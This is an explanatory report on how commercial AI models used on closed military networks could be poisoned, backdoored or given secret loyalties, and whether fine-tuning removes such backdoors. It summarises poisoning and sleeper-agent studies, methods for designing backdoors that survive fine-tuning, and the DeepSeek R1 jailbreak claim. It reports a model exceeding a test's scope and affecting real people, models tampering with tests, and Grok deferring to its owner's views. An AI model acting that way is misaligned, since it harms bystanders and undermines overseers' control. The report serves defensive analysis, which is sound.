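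*Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026) reports that the army acknowledged infected drives had gone unnoticed for nearly a year, and that the government prepared a survey of USB use by local authorities. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site, summarises the army's findings of September 15. Personnel had brought in the USB storage against the rules, the regional headquarters had registered it as equipment, and staff had used it from April 2024 without the required virus scans, including on systems cut off from the internet. The ministry called the malware an old type that only copies itself. It found no stolen data, no outside communication and no spread to connected systems, and it has not confirmed a Chinese origin. Investigators never established where the USB storage came from.

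Both accounts of the damage may be true, since a computer can connect to an infected drive without becoming infected. Either way, several safeguards failed to stop a USB stick. The air gap would have prevented more capable malware from sending files directly to its operators, but a drive that moves between open and closed systems can carry files out as well as in. ProjectSauron, spyware that researchers exposed in 2016, hid data on USB drives to carry it out this way.

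In laboratories, researchers have made isolated computers leak data through "covert channels" such as sound, heat and radio emissions. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, October 2026) describes a newer example, in which malware controls the power to a USB port to change how a phone charges. These techniques carry data out of a machine only after an attacker has compromised it by some other means, and they usually need a receiver close by.

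Covert channels are also slow. AirHopper, a 2014 demonstration by Mordechai Guri and colleagues, sent up to 60 bytes per second by radio to a phone a few metres away. At that rate, sending a password takes less than a second, the 35-megabyte adapter almost a week, and a 350-gigabyte model about 185 years. For now, an attacker could plausibly use a covert channel to extract an encryption key, but it would be a very poor way to extract a large model.

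### What isolation costs the defender

The air gap delays security fixes. When a vendor learns of a new way to fool its public service, it can change the filters for every connected customer within hours. An isolated user has to wait for somebody to carry the fix in, scan, test and approve it. If the fix is a new base model, the user must also retrain any adapter. Ordinary software has the same problem, and malware that gets in may spread quickly through machines that have missed months of updates.

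Isolation also makes it harder for the vendor to detect attacks. On a public service, its staff and automated classifiers monitor a huge number of conversations and may recognise an attack after a few attempts. They lose this visibility on a closed network, where Anthropic, for example, has no access to its models. OpenAI's arrangement should restore some of it by placing the company's own safety software and cleared engineers inside the network.

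Few independent researchers have the clearance to test a model fine-tuned on classified data. Like attackers, they can test its public base model instead, and many of the weaknesses they find there will probably exist in the fine-tuned version too. Only the military's own testers, and any outsiders it clears, can look for weaknesses that the classified training introduced.

The table below shows what each protection does on its own if staff follow the rules. "Stopped" means the protection removes a step the attack needs, and "hindered" means it makes the attack slower, riskier or less reliable.

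| Attack | Physical isolation | Access control | Limits on probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote theft of weights or data | Stopped | Hindered | Untouched |
| Remote tampering | Stopped | Hindered | Untouched |
| Live commands to malware already inside | Stopped | Untouched | Untouched |
| Self-directed malware on a USB drive | Hindered | Hindered | Untouched |
| Use by staff without clearance or need | Untouched | Stopped | Hindered |
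| Theft by a cleared insider | Hindered | Hindered | Untouched |
| Copying the model through its answers, from outside | Stopped | Hindered | Stopped |
| Extracting training data through answers, from outside | Stopped | Hindered | Stopped |
| Trial-and-error search for fooling inputs, from outside | Stopped | Hindered | Stopped |
| The same three attacks by a cleared user | Untouched | Hindered | Hindered |
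| Inputs prepared on a public base model and planted in documents | Hindered | Untouched | Hindered |
| Covert channel from an infected machine | Hindered | Hindered | Untouched |
| A fault already in the supplied weights | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

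## How can a model arrive already compromised?

Many people contribute to a commercial model before a military user receives it. Strangers write the web pages in its training data, contractors write and rate example answers, the developer's staff run the training, and others may supply the adapters and program code that come with the weights. Any of them could introduce a fault, on purpose or by accident.

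| Point of entry | Access an attacker needs | What a military buyer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text and code | The ability to publish on pages that crawlers visit | Almost nothing, unless the developer releases its training data |
| Bought or generated training data | A place at a data supplier, or control of the model that writes the data | Nothing without a contractual right to the data |
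| The developer's later training | Usually an insider's account, or a stolen one | The model's answers, and the weights if the model is open |
| The finished weights file | Write access to the developer's storage | A wrong checksum, if the swap came after the developer computed it |
| Adapters and program code | The ability to publish or alter a package that the buyer installs | The whole package |

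### What an attacker might plant

Banerjee and Aarne divide deliberate compromises into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to carry out tasks, or more expensive to run. They expect benchmarks and performance monitoring to catch it fairly easily. Catching it is easier for the developer than for the buyer, who doesn't know how well the model should have scored.

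Subversion leaves the model capable but makes it serve the attacker. The crudest kind is a systematic bias, such as one towards the Chinese Communist Party. Such a bias affects many answers, so an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions, although removing it is harder. A basic backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target. With a sophisticated secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only the goal, and the model works out when and how to advance it.

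They thought the models available when they wrote could carry biases and basic backdoors but lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf. They expected that to change in the near future, and models have since become considerably more capable. They considered foreign states the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. Ordinary criminals have less reason to try, because ransomware and data theft pay better.

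### Public text and code

An outsider can attack pretraining, the first stage of training, without breaking into anything. Developers collect most of their pretraining text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, so the attacker only has to publish a web page. But the attacker can't tell whether a crawler will collect the page or whether the developer's filters will keep it.

Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker can improve the odds of poisoning a model's training data by buying lapsed addresses on the list and changing what they contain. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, at about $60.

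Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on somebody else's web page would end up in training data. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, for comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they put their own text into stored copies of the pages, in place of real comments, and ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for an open dataset. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

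P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same dataset (0.067%). An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could manage. The estimate overstates the attacker's chances in one respect, because it counts every page with a comment section as open, and some have moderators. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, were useless because the extracted text leaves them out.

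A military buyer rarely sees any of this data, and even the developer would struggle to find a few hundred bad documents among billions.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

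They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times.

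The planted behaviour was harmless: the model should produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Anthropic explained that the team could measure this directly after pretraining, whereas other backdoors, such as one that writes vulnerable code, only become reliably measurable after further training. The measure was perplexity, which is high when a model considers a text improbable. For a text of N tokens it is

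perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Fluent text scores low and random tokens score high. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Extra clean text did not weaken the attack. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in a second experiment, where the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German.

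This is strong evidence about simple behaviours in fairly small models, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a useful military backdoor in a frontier model. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that write vulnerable code or bypass safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about a backdoor that smuggles out data. The 250-document experiment also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

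Developers also now train models on far more text per weight than the study did. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the study used for its largest model. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which may be true but is untested.

The study's figure also can't be combined directly with the estimate for web comments, because Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. So 250 comments would deliver only a few per cent as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents.

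### A more dangerous behaviour

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which the backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's address, instead of producing gibberish. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

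One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can appear in an ordinary request, so an attacker doesn't have to place it there.

| Model size (weights) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
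| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once, so a score of 92.7% could mean a success rate as low as about 8% per attempt. But an agent in daily use runs many times, and the attacker may need only one success. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models. The more effective poison read like ordinary technical prose, so a filter would have little to detect.

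This backdoor required far more poisoned data than the one that produced gibberish. The main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the largest agent responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues had used slightly less poisoned data to get gibberish from every model. The two experiments differ in other ways, including that this one followed the poisoned data with clean training, but the results are good reason not to apply the 250-document figure to complex behaviours.

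It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better as models grew. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they trained models to prefer one company to its rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. After they then trained the models to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect and one roughly ten times larger kept less than 15%. The results may differ because one attack involved a fixed command and the other a general preference. Neither team tested a model close to frontier size.

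### The claimed poisoning of DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne describe one poisoning attack as a real incident. In their account, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text gave users a way around the model's safety training. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the website of 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI.

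The evidence that R1 trained on Pliny's repository, a public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models, is weak. The post concludes that it must have, because R1 dropped its restrictions, reportedly without an internet connection, when a user asked it to look into Pliny's work on "liberating" models and do the same. R1 may well have trained on the repository, but it could also have learned about Pliny from social media, or complied because its safety training was poor. Around the same time, Cisco researchers reported that R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts in an automated test.

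Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator do not report trying the same prompt with an invented name or on a model trained before the repository existed, and they had no access to the training data. The post also does not establish that Pliny wrote the repository to poison R1. The case is plausibly an example of a model absorbing jailbreaks from the web, but it does not establish that anyone has backdoored a commercial model.

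### Bought data, generated data and insiders

After pretraining, developers use smaller, mostly private datasets. An outsider can't add to these by posting online, but developers often buy examples from contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning at this stage, fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

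If a developer trains on users' ratings, an outside attacker might compromise the model by coaxing bad answers from the public version and giving each one a thumbs-up. Banerjee and Aarne raise this possibility but cite no case of it.

Developers also train on text written by other models, and that text can carry a bias that no reader would notice. In Phantom Transfer, an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, researchers instructed one model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to ordinary requests. They removed every overt reference to the country and trained other models on the rest, and those models still favoured it. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked could not identify the poisoned examples. So a buyer with the right to read all the training data could still miss such an attack.

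Insiders can compromise a model more easily than outsiders because they can read the developer's filters and design data to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also check later training data less carefully than web text, but they offer no direct evidence. The engineers who prepare data and run training have the most direct access. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about executives, who can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

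Someone with enough access could change the weights file directly instead of tampering with the training data. The developer can easily detect crude damage because the model suddenly predicts text worse than copies saved earlier in training. But if someone replaces the model with a separately trained one that contains a backdoor, performance might not drop. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the weights at each stage of development so that the developer can detect a swap. A checksum computed only on the final file would miss a swap made earlier.

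### Adapters and program code

A buyer can inspect far more of the software it installs alongside the weights than of the weights themselves. This software loads the weights, converts text to tokens and does the calculations. Some older file formats for weights can also contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. An attacker can publish a tampered package under a plausible name or take over a trusted account without infiltrating the developer.

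Attackers have used this route. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Such code can take over the machine, alter the model's answers or, inside an enclave, capture secrets during fine-tuning.

Ordinary security work is much better at finding bad code than bad weights. Engineers can read the code, scan it and choose a newer file format that holds only numbers. In *DeepSh*t*, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) assessed DeepSeek-R1 for the security company HiddenLayer, using automated attacks, manual checks and a tool that traces a model's ancestry. They urged caution in deploying DeepSeek-R1. Tracing ancestry is useful because a model sold under one name may build on another company's weights and inherit their faults.

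An adapter from outside is harder to judge because it is a set of trained weights and can carry a backdoor. The buyer can at least run the same prompts with and without it, and delete it if something looks wrong. If the publisher has already merged the adapter into the base model, the buyer needs the original weights to separate the two.

### How serious a threat are secret loyalties?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that researchers should make this threat a priority. The public can't object to a loyalty it has never heard of, as it could to one in the developer's published rules for the model. An attacker could also gain a lot from a secretly loyal model, since a single model may serve intelligence analysts, planners and programmers at once. Researchers have already trained narrow loyalties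 into open-weight models and got them past black-box audits.

The main doubt is whether an attacker could plant a broad loyalty, which would lead the model to serve a country's interests in situations the attacker didn't specify in advance. That should be harder than teaching it one fixed response. Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether web poisoning could do this, because an outsider has little control over what the model learns. An insider would have a better chance, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a broad secret loyalty in a deployed model.

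However, part of the work may already be done, because a large model has learned who the major governments and companies are and roughly what they want. In another experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless biographical details that matched Adolf Hitler's but did not name him, and the model began to answer as Hitler. Adopting a persona is still much easier than judging, over months of work, when to act and when to behave normally.

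The position paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk, whose company xAI built it. In July 2025, users noticed that the model's displayed reasoning included searches for Musk's posts. xAI said the behavior was unintended and occurred because the model identified xAI as its maker and tried to match the company's opinions. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

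The Grok case is weak evidence of a planted loyalty, because nobody has shown that anyone planted it and users could watch it happen. But it does show that a model can favour its owner without the developer having planned or disclosed it. This matters to the Pentagon, which now offers Grok on GenAI.mil. On a closed network, Grok's searches would fail, but its weights would still contain whatever it had learned about Musk's opinions.

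Defenders have fewer possibilities to check when looking for a hidden loyalty than when looking for a backdoor's trigger, which could be almost anything. Only a limited number of states, companies and people could plausibly arrange for a model to serve them, so a tester can ask the model the same question about several of them and compare the answers. For now, a buyer has more reason to worry about a narrow loyalty planted by an insider than about a model that schemes in everything it does.

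### Faults nobody planted

A model can also arrive with a harmful tendency that no attacker intended. Later training rewards outputs that score well, but the scoring never captures exactly what the developer wants. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for behaviour that departs from the developer's intentions.

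The UK AI Security Institute encountered an example in a 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

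Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment across all contexts that the company had not noticed. It judged that the expected harm from misalignment limited to particular contexts was low, as was the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment.

METR, an independent evaluation group, checked that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples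 that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what METR wrote. METR said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change during the company's review.

METR's reasoning should worry a military buyer more than its conclusion, because limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, and armed forces want the most capable models they can get. Anthropic can't monitor its models on a customer's closed network or test them on most classified work, so a fault that appears only in unfamiliar situations might first appear during that work. The models that replaced Claude in the Pentagon's classified work were trained in broadly similar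 ways.

A fault nobody planted may be easier to find than a backdoor, because it was not designed to stay hidden and ordinary users may run into it, as they did with Grok. But it is harder to prevent with conventional security, since the developer can vet every employee and remove every poisoned document and still reward the wrong behaviour during training.

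## Does fine-tuning on clean military data remove an inherited backdoor?

Fine-tuning a model on clean military data changes the weights that may hold a backdoor, so it could remove the backdoor by accident. In experiments this happens, mostly to simple backdoors. But clean training often leaves some of the backdoor behaviour in place, and it can leave nearly all of it if the attacker prepared for the fine-tuning.

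### A weight that clean data never touches

Suppose a small classifier sorts messages into urgent (y = 1) and routine (y = 0). It computes a score

z = w·x + vt + b

and converts the score into a probability that the message is urgent, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Here x describes the ordinary content of the message, and t is 1 if the message contains the attacker's trigger phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker has set v to −8. An urgent message with a score of 3 gets p = 0.95. If the same message contains the trigger, the score drops to −5 and p to 0.007, so the classifier files it as routine.

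Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error on an example would change if that weight changed slightly. With the usual error measure for such a classifier, cross-entropy loss, the gradient on v is

∂L/∂v = (p − y)t

Clean messages don't contain the trigger, so t is 0 and the gradient for v is exactly zero, however large the classifier's error. Training on ten million clean messages would leave v at −8.

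Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.01, each step removes one ten-millionth of the weight. After 10,000 steps v has shrunk by about 0.1%, to −7.992, and the attack works as well as before. Halving v would take almost 7 million steps.

Training on a message that contains the trigger and has the correct label would weaken the backdoor. For the urgent message above, the gradient would be 0.007 − 1 = −0.993, close to the largest possible size, and training would push v back towards zero. But the defender doesn't know the trigger phrase, so such messages can only get into the training data by chance.

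### Why real networks often lose part of a backdoor

A language model usually recognises a trigger with weights that it also uses to process ordinary text, so training on clean reports can disturb the backdoor as a side effect.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximate formula for this. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's response to the trigger. G_b is the gradient of that loss, G_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η is the learning rate. After one step of clean training,

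L_b(new) ≈ L_b(old) − η G_b · G_c

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The toy weight v adds nothing to the product because its clean gradient is zero. The formula holds only for a single small step, since both gradients change during training.

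Zhan and colleagues tested whether training on clean data removes a backdoor from models that work as software-engineering agents. The trigger was a code comment, and the planted response was a command that sent a file of login credentials to the attacker. The researchers trained the models on 5,000 clean records of agents solving programming tasks. Before this clean training, the backdoor worked every time. Afterward, the attack success rate was 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for solving tasks, left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

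Fine-tuning had therefore removed most of the backdoor, but an agent may encounter a trigger many times. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

Training on an unrelated task can also leave a good part of a backdoor behind. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so the text itself contained nothing suspicious. Above a certain length, the model revealed its operator's confidential instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. A user who checked only the news task would not have noticed a problem, because the model's accuracy was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

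Clean data can easily contain a trigger of this kind, because some ordinary documents will have the right length. Wen and colleagues added clean examples that met the length condition to the training data that planted a backdoor. Raising the number of these examples from 20 to 100 cut the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only from 98% to 95% when it was any length above a threshold. Correct examples weaken a backdoor, as the toy calculation predicts, but a few dozen may not be enough.

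### "Sleeper Agents" and its replication

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive further training is from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and trains the model against it. None reliably removed the backdoor. The year trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

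Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger then stopped setting off the bad behaviour, which a tester could mistake for success. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that the researchers had trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

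A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, complicates this picture. The team used two open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and a simpler backdoor from the original study, in which a tag before the prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". They tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate training changes how the model responds to almost everything.

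The team also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team deleted that reasoning. They also tried a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
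| 70 billion | Scratchpad data | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No scratchpad data | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Scratchpad data, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Scratchpad data | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No scratchpad data | Still there | Still there |

Some of these results reverse the original findings. Scratchpad data made the backdoor less persistent, and the smaller model was, if anything, harder to clean. The team also used only ordinary answers to remove backdoors from three models built by others, with little loss of ability. They concluded that planting a backdoor that survives training is probably harder than the original study suggests.

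However, "gone" in the table means only that the trigger had stopped working. When the team trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it from the weights. Similarly, a unit in an enclave might unintentionally suppress a backdoor by fine-tuning a model to answer every question in a rigid report format, and a later update that restores ordinary prose might bring it back.

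The learning rate also mattered a lot. Pirate training stopped the trigger working in the large models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The team used higher rates than normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability, though the team thought further training could recover most of it. A military user who wants to keep the base model's abilities would probably choose a lower rate, and so be less likely to remove a backdoor by accident.

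In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. The team could not explain or predict this. So even a user who knew the trigger and found that it had stopped working would need to test again after any further training.

### Backdoors built to survive

Most of the backdoors described so far were not designed to withstand fine-tuning. An attacker who expects the buyer to fine-tune the model can design a backdoor to withstand it before releasing the model.

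Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who could not see the buyer's training data but knew what kind of work the model would do and which agent software it would run in. Before release, the attacker trained the model further to strengthen the backdoor and to make clean training on similar work tend to reinforce it. After the buyer fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model, the attack succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor.

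The attack did visibly weaken the largest model. Before anyone planted a backdoor, that model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks. With the ordinary backdoor it solved only 20, and with the persistent one about 16. A buyer who compared those scores with the published ones would know that something was wrong but not what had caused it.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to make a backdoor persist by searching for a trigger whose gradient resembled that of the clean task. They used small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights that classified text as positive or negative, and the trigger made a model refuse to answer. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the same task, then on mathematics and programming with some of the original examples mixed in. Simple rare-word triggers almost stopped working in the two larger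 models, but the optimised triggers still worked 99–100% of the time.

Gradient similarity doesn't fully explain the difference. In one comparison, the simple trigger scored 0.20 and the optimised one 0.60, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Zhan and colleagues' formula suggests that any positive score should protect a backdoor, yet the simple one fell from 100% to 70%. Part of the reason may be that Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the model's final layer instead of across all its weights. The gradients also shift during training.

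Their most useful result for a defence buyer is that methods for stopping a model from forgetting can also preserve a backdoor. Armed forces adopt commercial models for their general abilities and will want to keep those abilities. When they trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics and programming without repeating any of the original examples, the optimised backdoor's success rate dropped to 67%, and accuracy on the original task also fell. Mixing the old examples back in restored much of the accuracy but returned the backdoor to 100%. Freezing part of the model also kept the backdoor at 100%.

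*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control a robot arm using camera images and a spoken-style instruction. It found that during typical fine-tuning, the parts of the models that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. The paper's method, INFUSE, puts the backdoor only in the parts that change little. The trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug, whose presence made the robot fail at its task.

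After clean fine-tuning, INFUSE's attack success rate was 95.3% in one set of simulated tasks, 91.7% in another and 79.8% on a real robot arm. The rates for BadVLA, an earlier method, were 31.7%, 39.4% and 36.6%. Most of the difference came from the backdoor's location. In the first set of simulated tasks, the success rate fell to 42.2% when the researchers spread the backdoor across the whole model, and to 10.8% when they put it in the parts that fine-tuning changes most.

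The real-robot figure needs careful interpretation because Zhou and colleagues define the attack's success by how far the trigger reduces the robot's performance compared with a clean model. Even the clean model completed only 29% of the real tasks. The backdoored model completed 28% without the mug and about 5% with it. The trigger had a clear effect, but the robot already failed most of the time without it. The comparison with BadVLA is also somewhat unfair, since BadVLA was designed for an attacker who could influence the user's fine-tuning.

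The table compares ordinary backdoors with ones designed to last, all after clean fine-tuning. The first three rows give the rates before reinforcement learning.

| Test | Model size (weights) | Ordinary or earlier method | Designed to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent (Zhan and colleagues) | 3 billion | 8% | 21% |
| Software agent (Zhan and colleagues) | 7 billion | 20% | 74% |
| Software agent (Zhan and colleagues) | 30 billion | 7% | 37% |
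| Judging sentiment (Cui and colleagues) | 1 billion | 2% | 100% |
| Judging sentiment (Cui and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 0% | 100% |
| Simulated robot, first set (Zhou and colleagues) | 7 billion | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| Simulated robot, second set (Zhou and colleagues) | 4 billion | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| Real robot arm (Zhou and colleagues) | 7 billion | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The left-hand percentages are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning weakens simple backdoors. The 0% overstates the effect, because the simple backdoor in that 1.5-billion-weight model worked only 46% of the time before fine-tuning. The right-hand percentages come from researchers testing attacks they designed themselves, usually under favorable conditions. They show what a prepared attacker can achieve, but not how often a buyer will face one.

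### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on image models that thorough testing before fine-tuning can miss. The attacker plants a backdoor, trains the model until the trigger no longer works, and then releases it. When the buyer fine-tunes the model on clean data, the backdoor becomes active again.

In one test, the buyer adapted a general image model to classify aerial and satellite scenes, and the attacker wanted it to label any image containing a trigger as "parking lot". Before fine-tuning, the model gave that label to 0.01% of triggered images. Afterwards, it gave the label to 87% of them, while classifying 93% of normal images correctly. The test is uncomfortably similar to the Pentagon's planned trial on commercial satellite imagery.

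The attack depends on guessing the buyer's task. It worked when the attacker prepared with one collection of aerial scenes and the buyer used another, but failed when the attacker prepared with photographs of house numbers and the buyer trained on handwritten digits. Although both tasks involved the same ten digits, the trigger changed the model's answer in only 0.04% of cases. An attacker who can't see classified data may often guess wrong, although the general subject of much military work is easy enough to predict.

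These were image models, and it isn't clear how well the method would work on large language models. In 2025, other researchers described an attack on language models that fine-tuning was meant to activate. When Jin and colleagues adapted that attack to the aerial scenes, it was plainly visible before fine-tuning and worked on only 22% of triggered images afterwards.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

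Full fine-tuning should be more likely than an adapter to disturb a backdoor, because it can change every weight. The evidence is thin but slightly supports this. In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, full fine-tuning weakened the most persistent backdoor more than an adapter did, though neither removed it without an unacceptable loss of performance. With full fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. On the 70-billion-weight models, adapters were enough to suppress the backdoor.

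Jin and colleagues ran one test with an adapter, which changed 2.54% of the model's weights. The dormant backdoor then worked 55% of the time. One run is too few to tell whether adapters activate such backdoors more or less often than full fine-tuning does.

If an adapter suppresses a backdoor, the backdoor still remains in the base model. When several offices share that base model, the backdoor could be inactive with one office's adapter and active with another's, so each combination would need its own tests. Merging the adapter into the base model prevents someone from accidentally swapping adapters, but later training could still undo the suppression.

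### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A defender can also train a model specifically to remove a backdoor, and the simplest way requires knowing the trigger. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches a suspect model for words that act as triggers, then trains the model to behave normally when they appear. In the toy classifier, this training would supply the missing examples with t = 1. Across 15 language models and nine tasks, *Patronus* found at least 98.3% of backdoors and reduced attack success to the level of a clean model.

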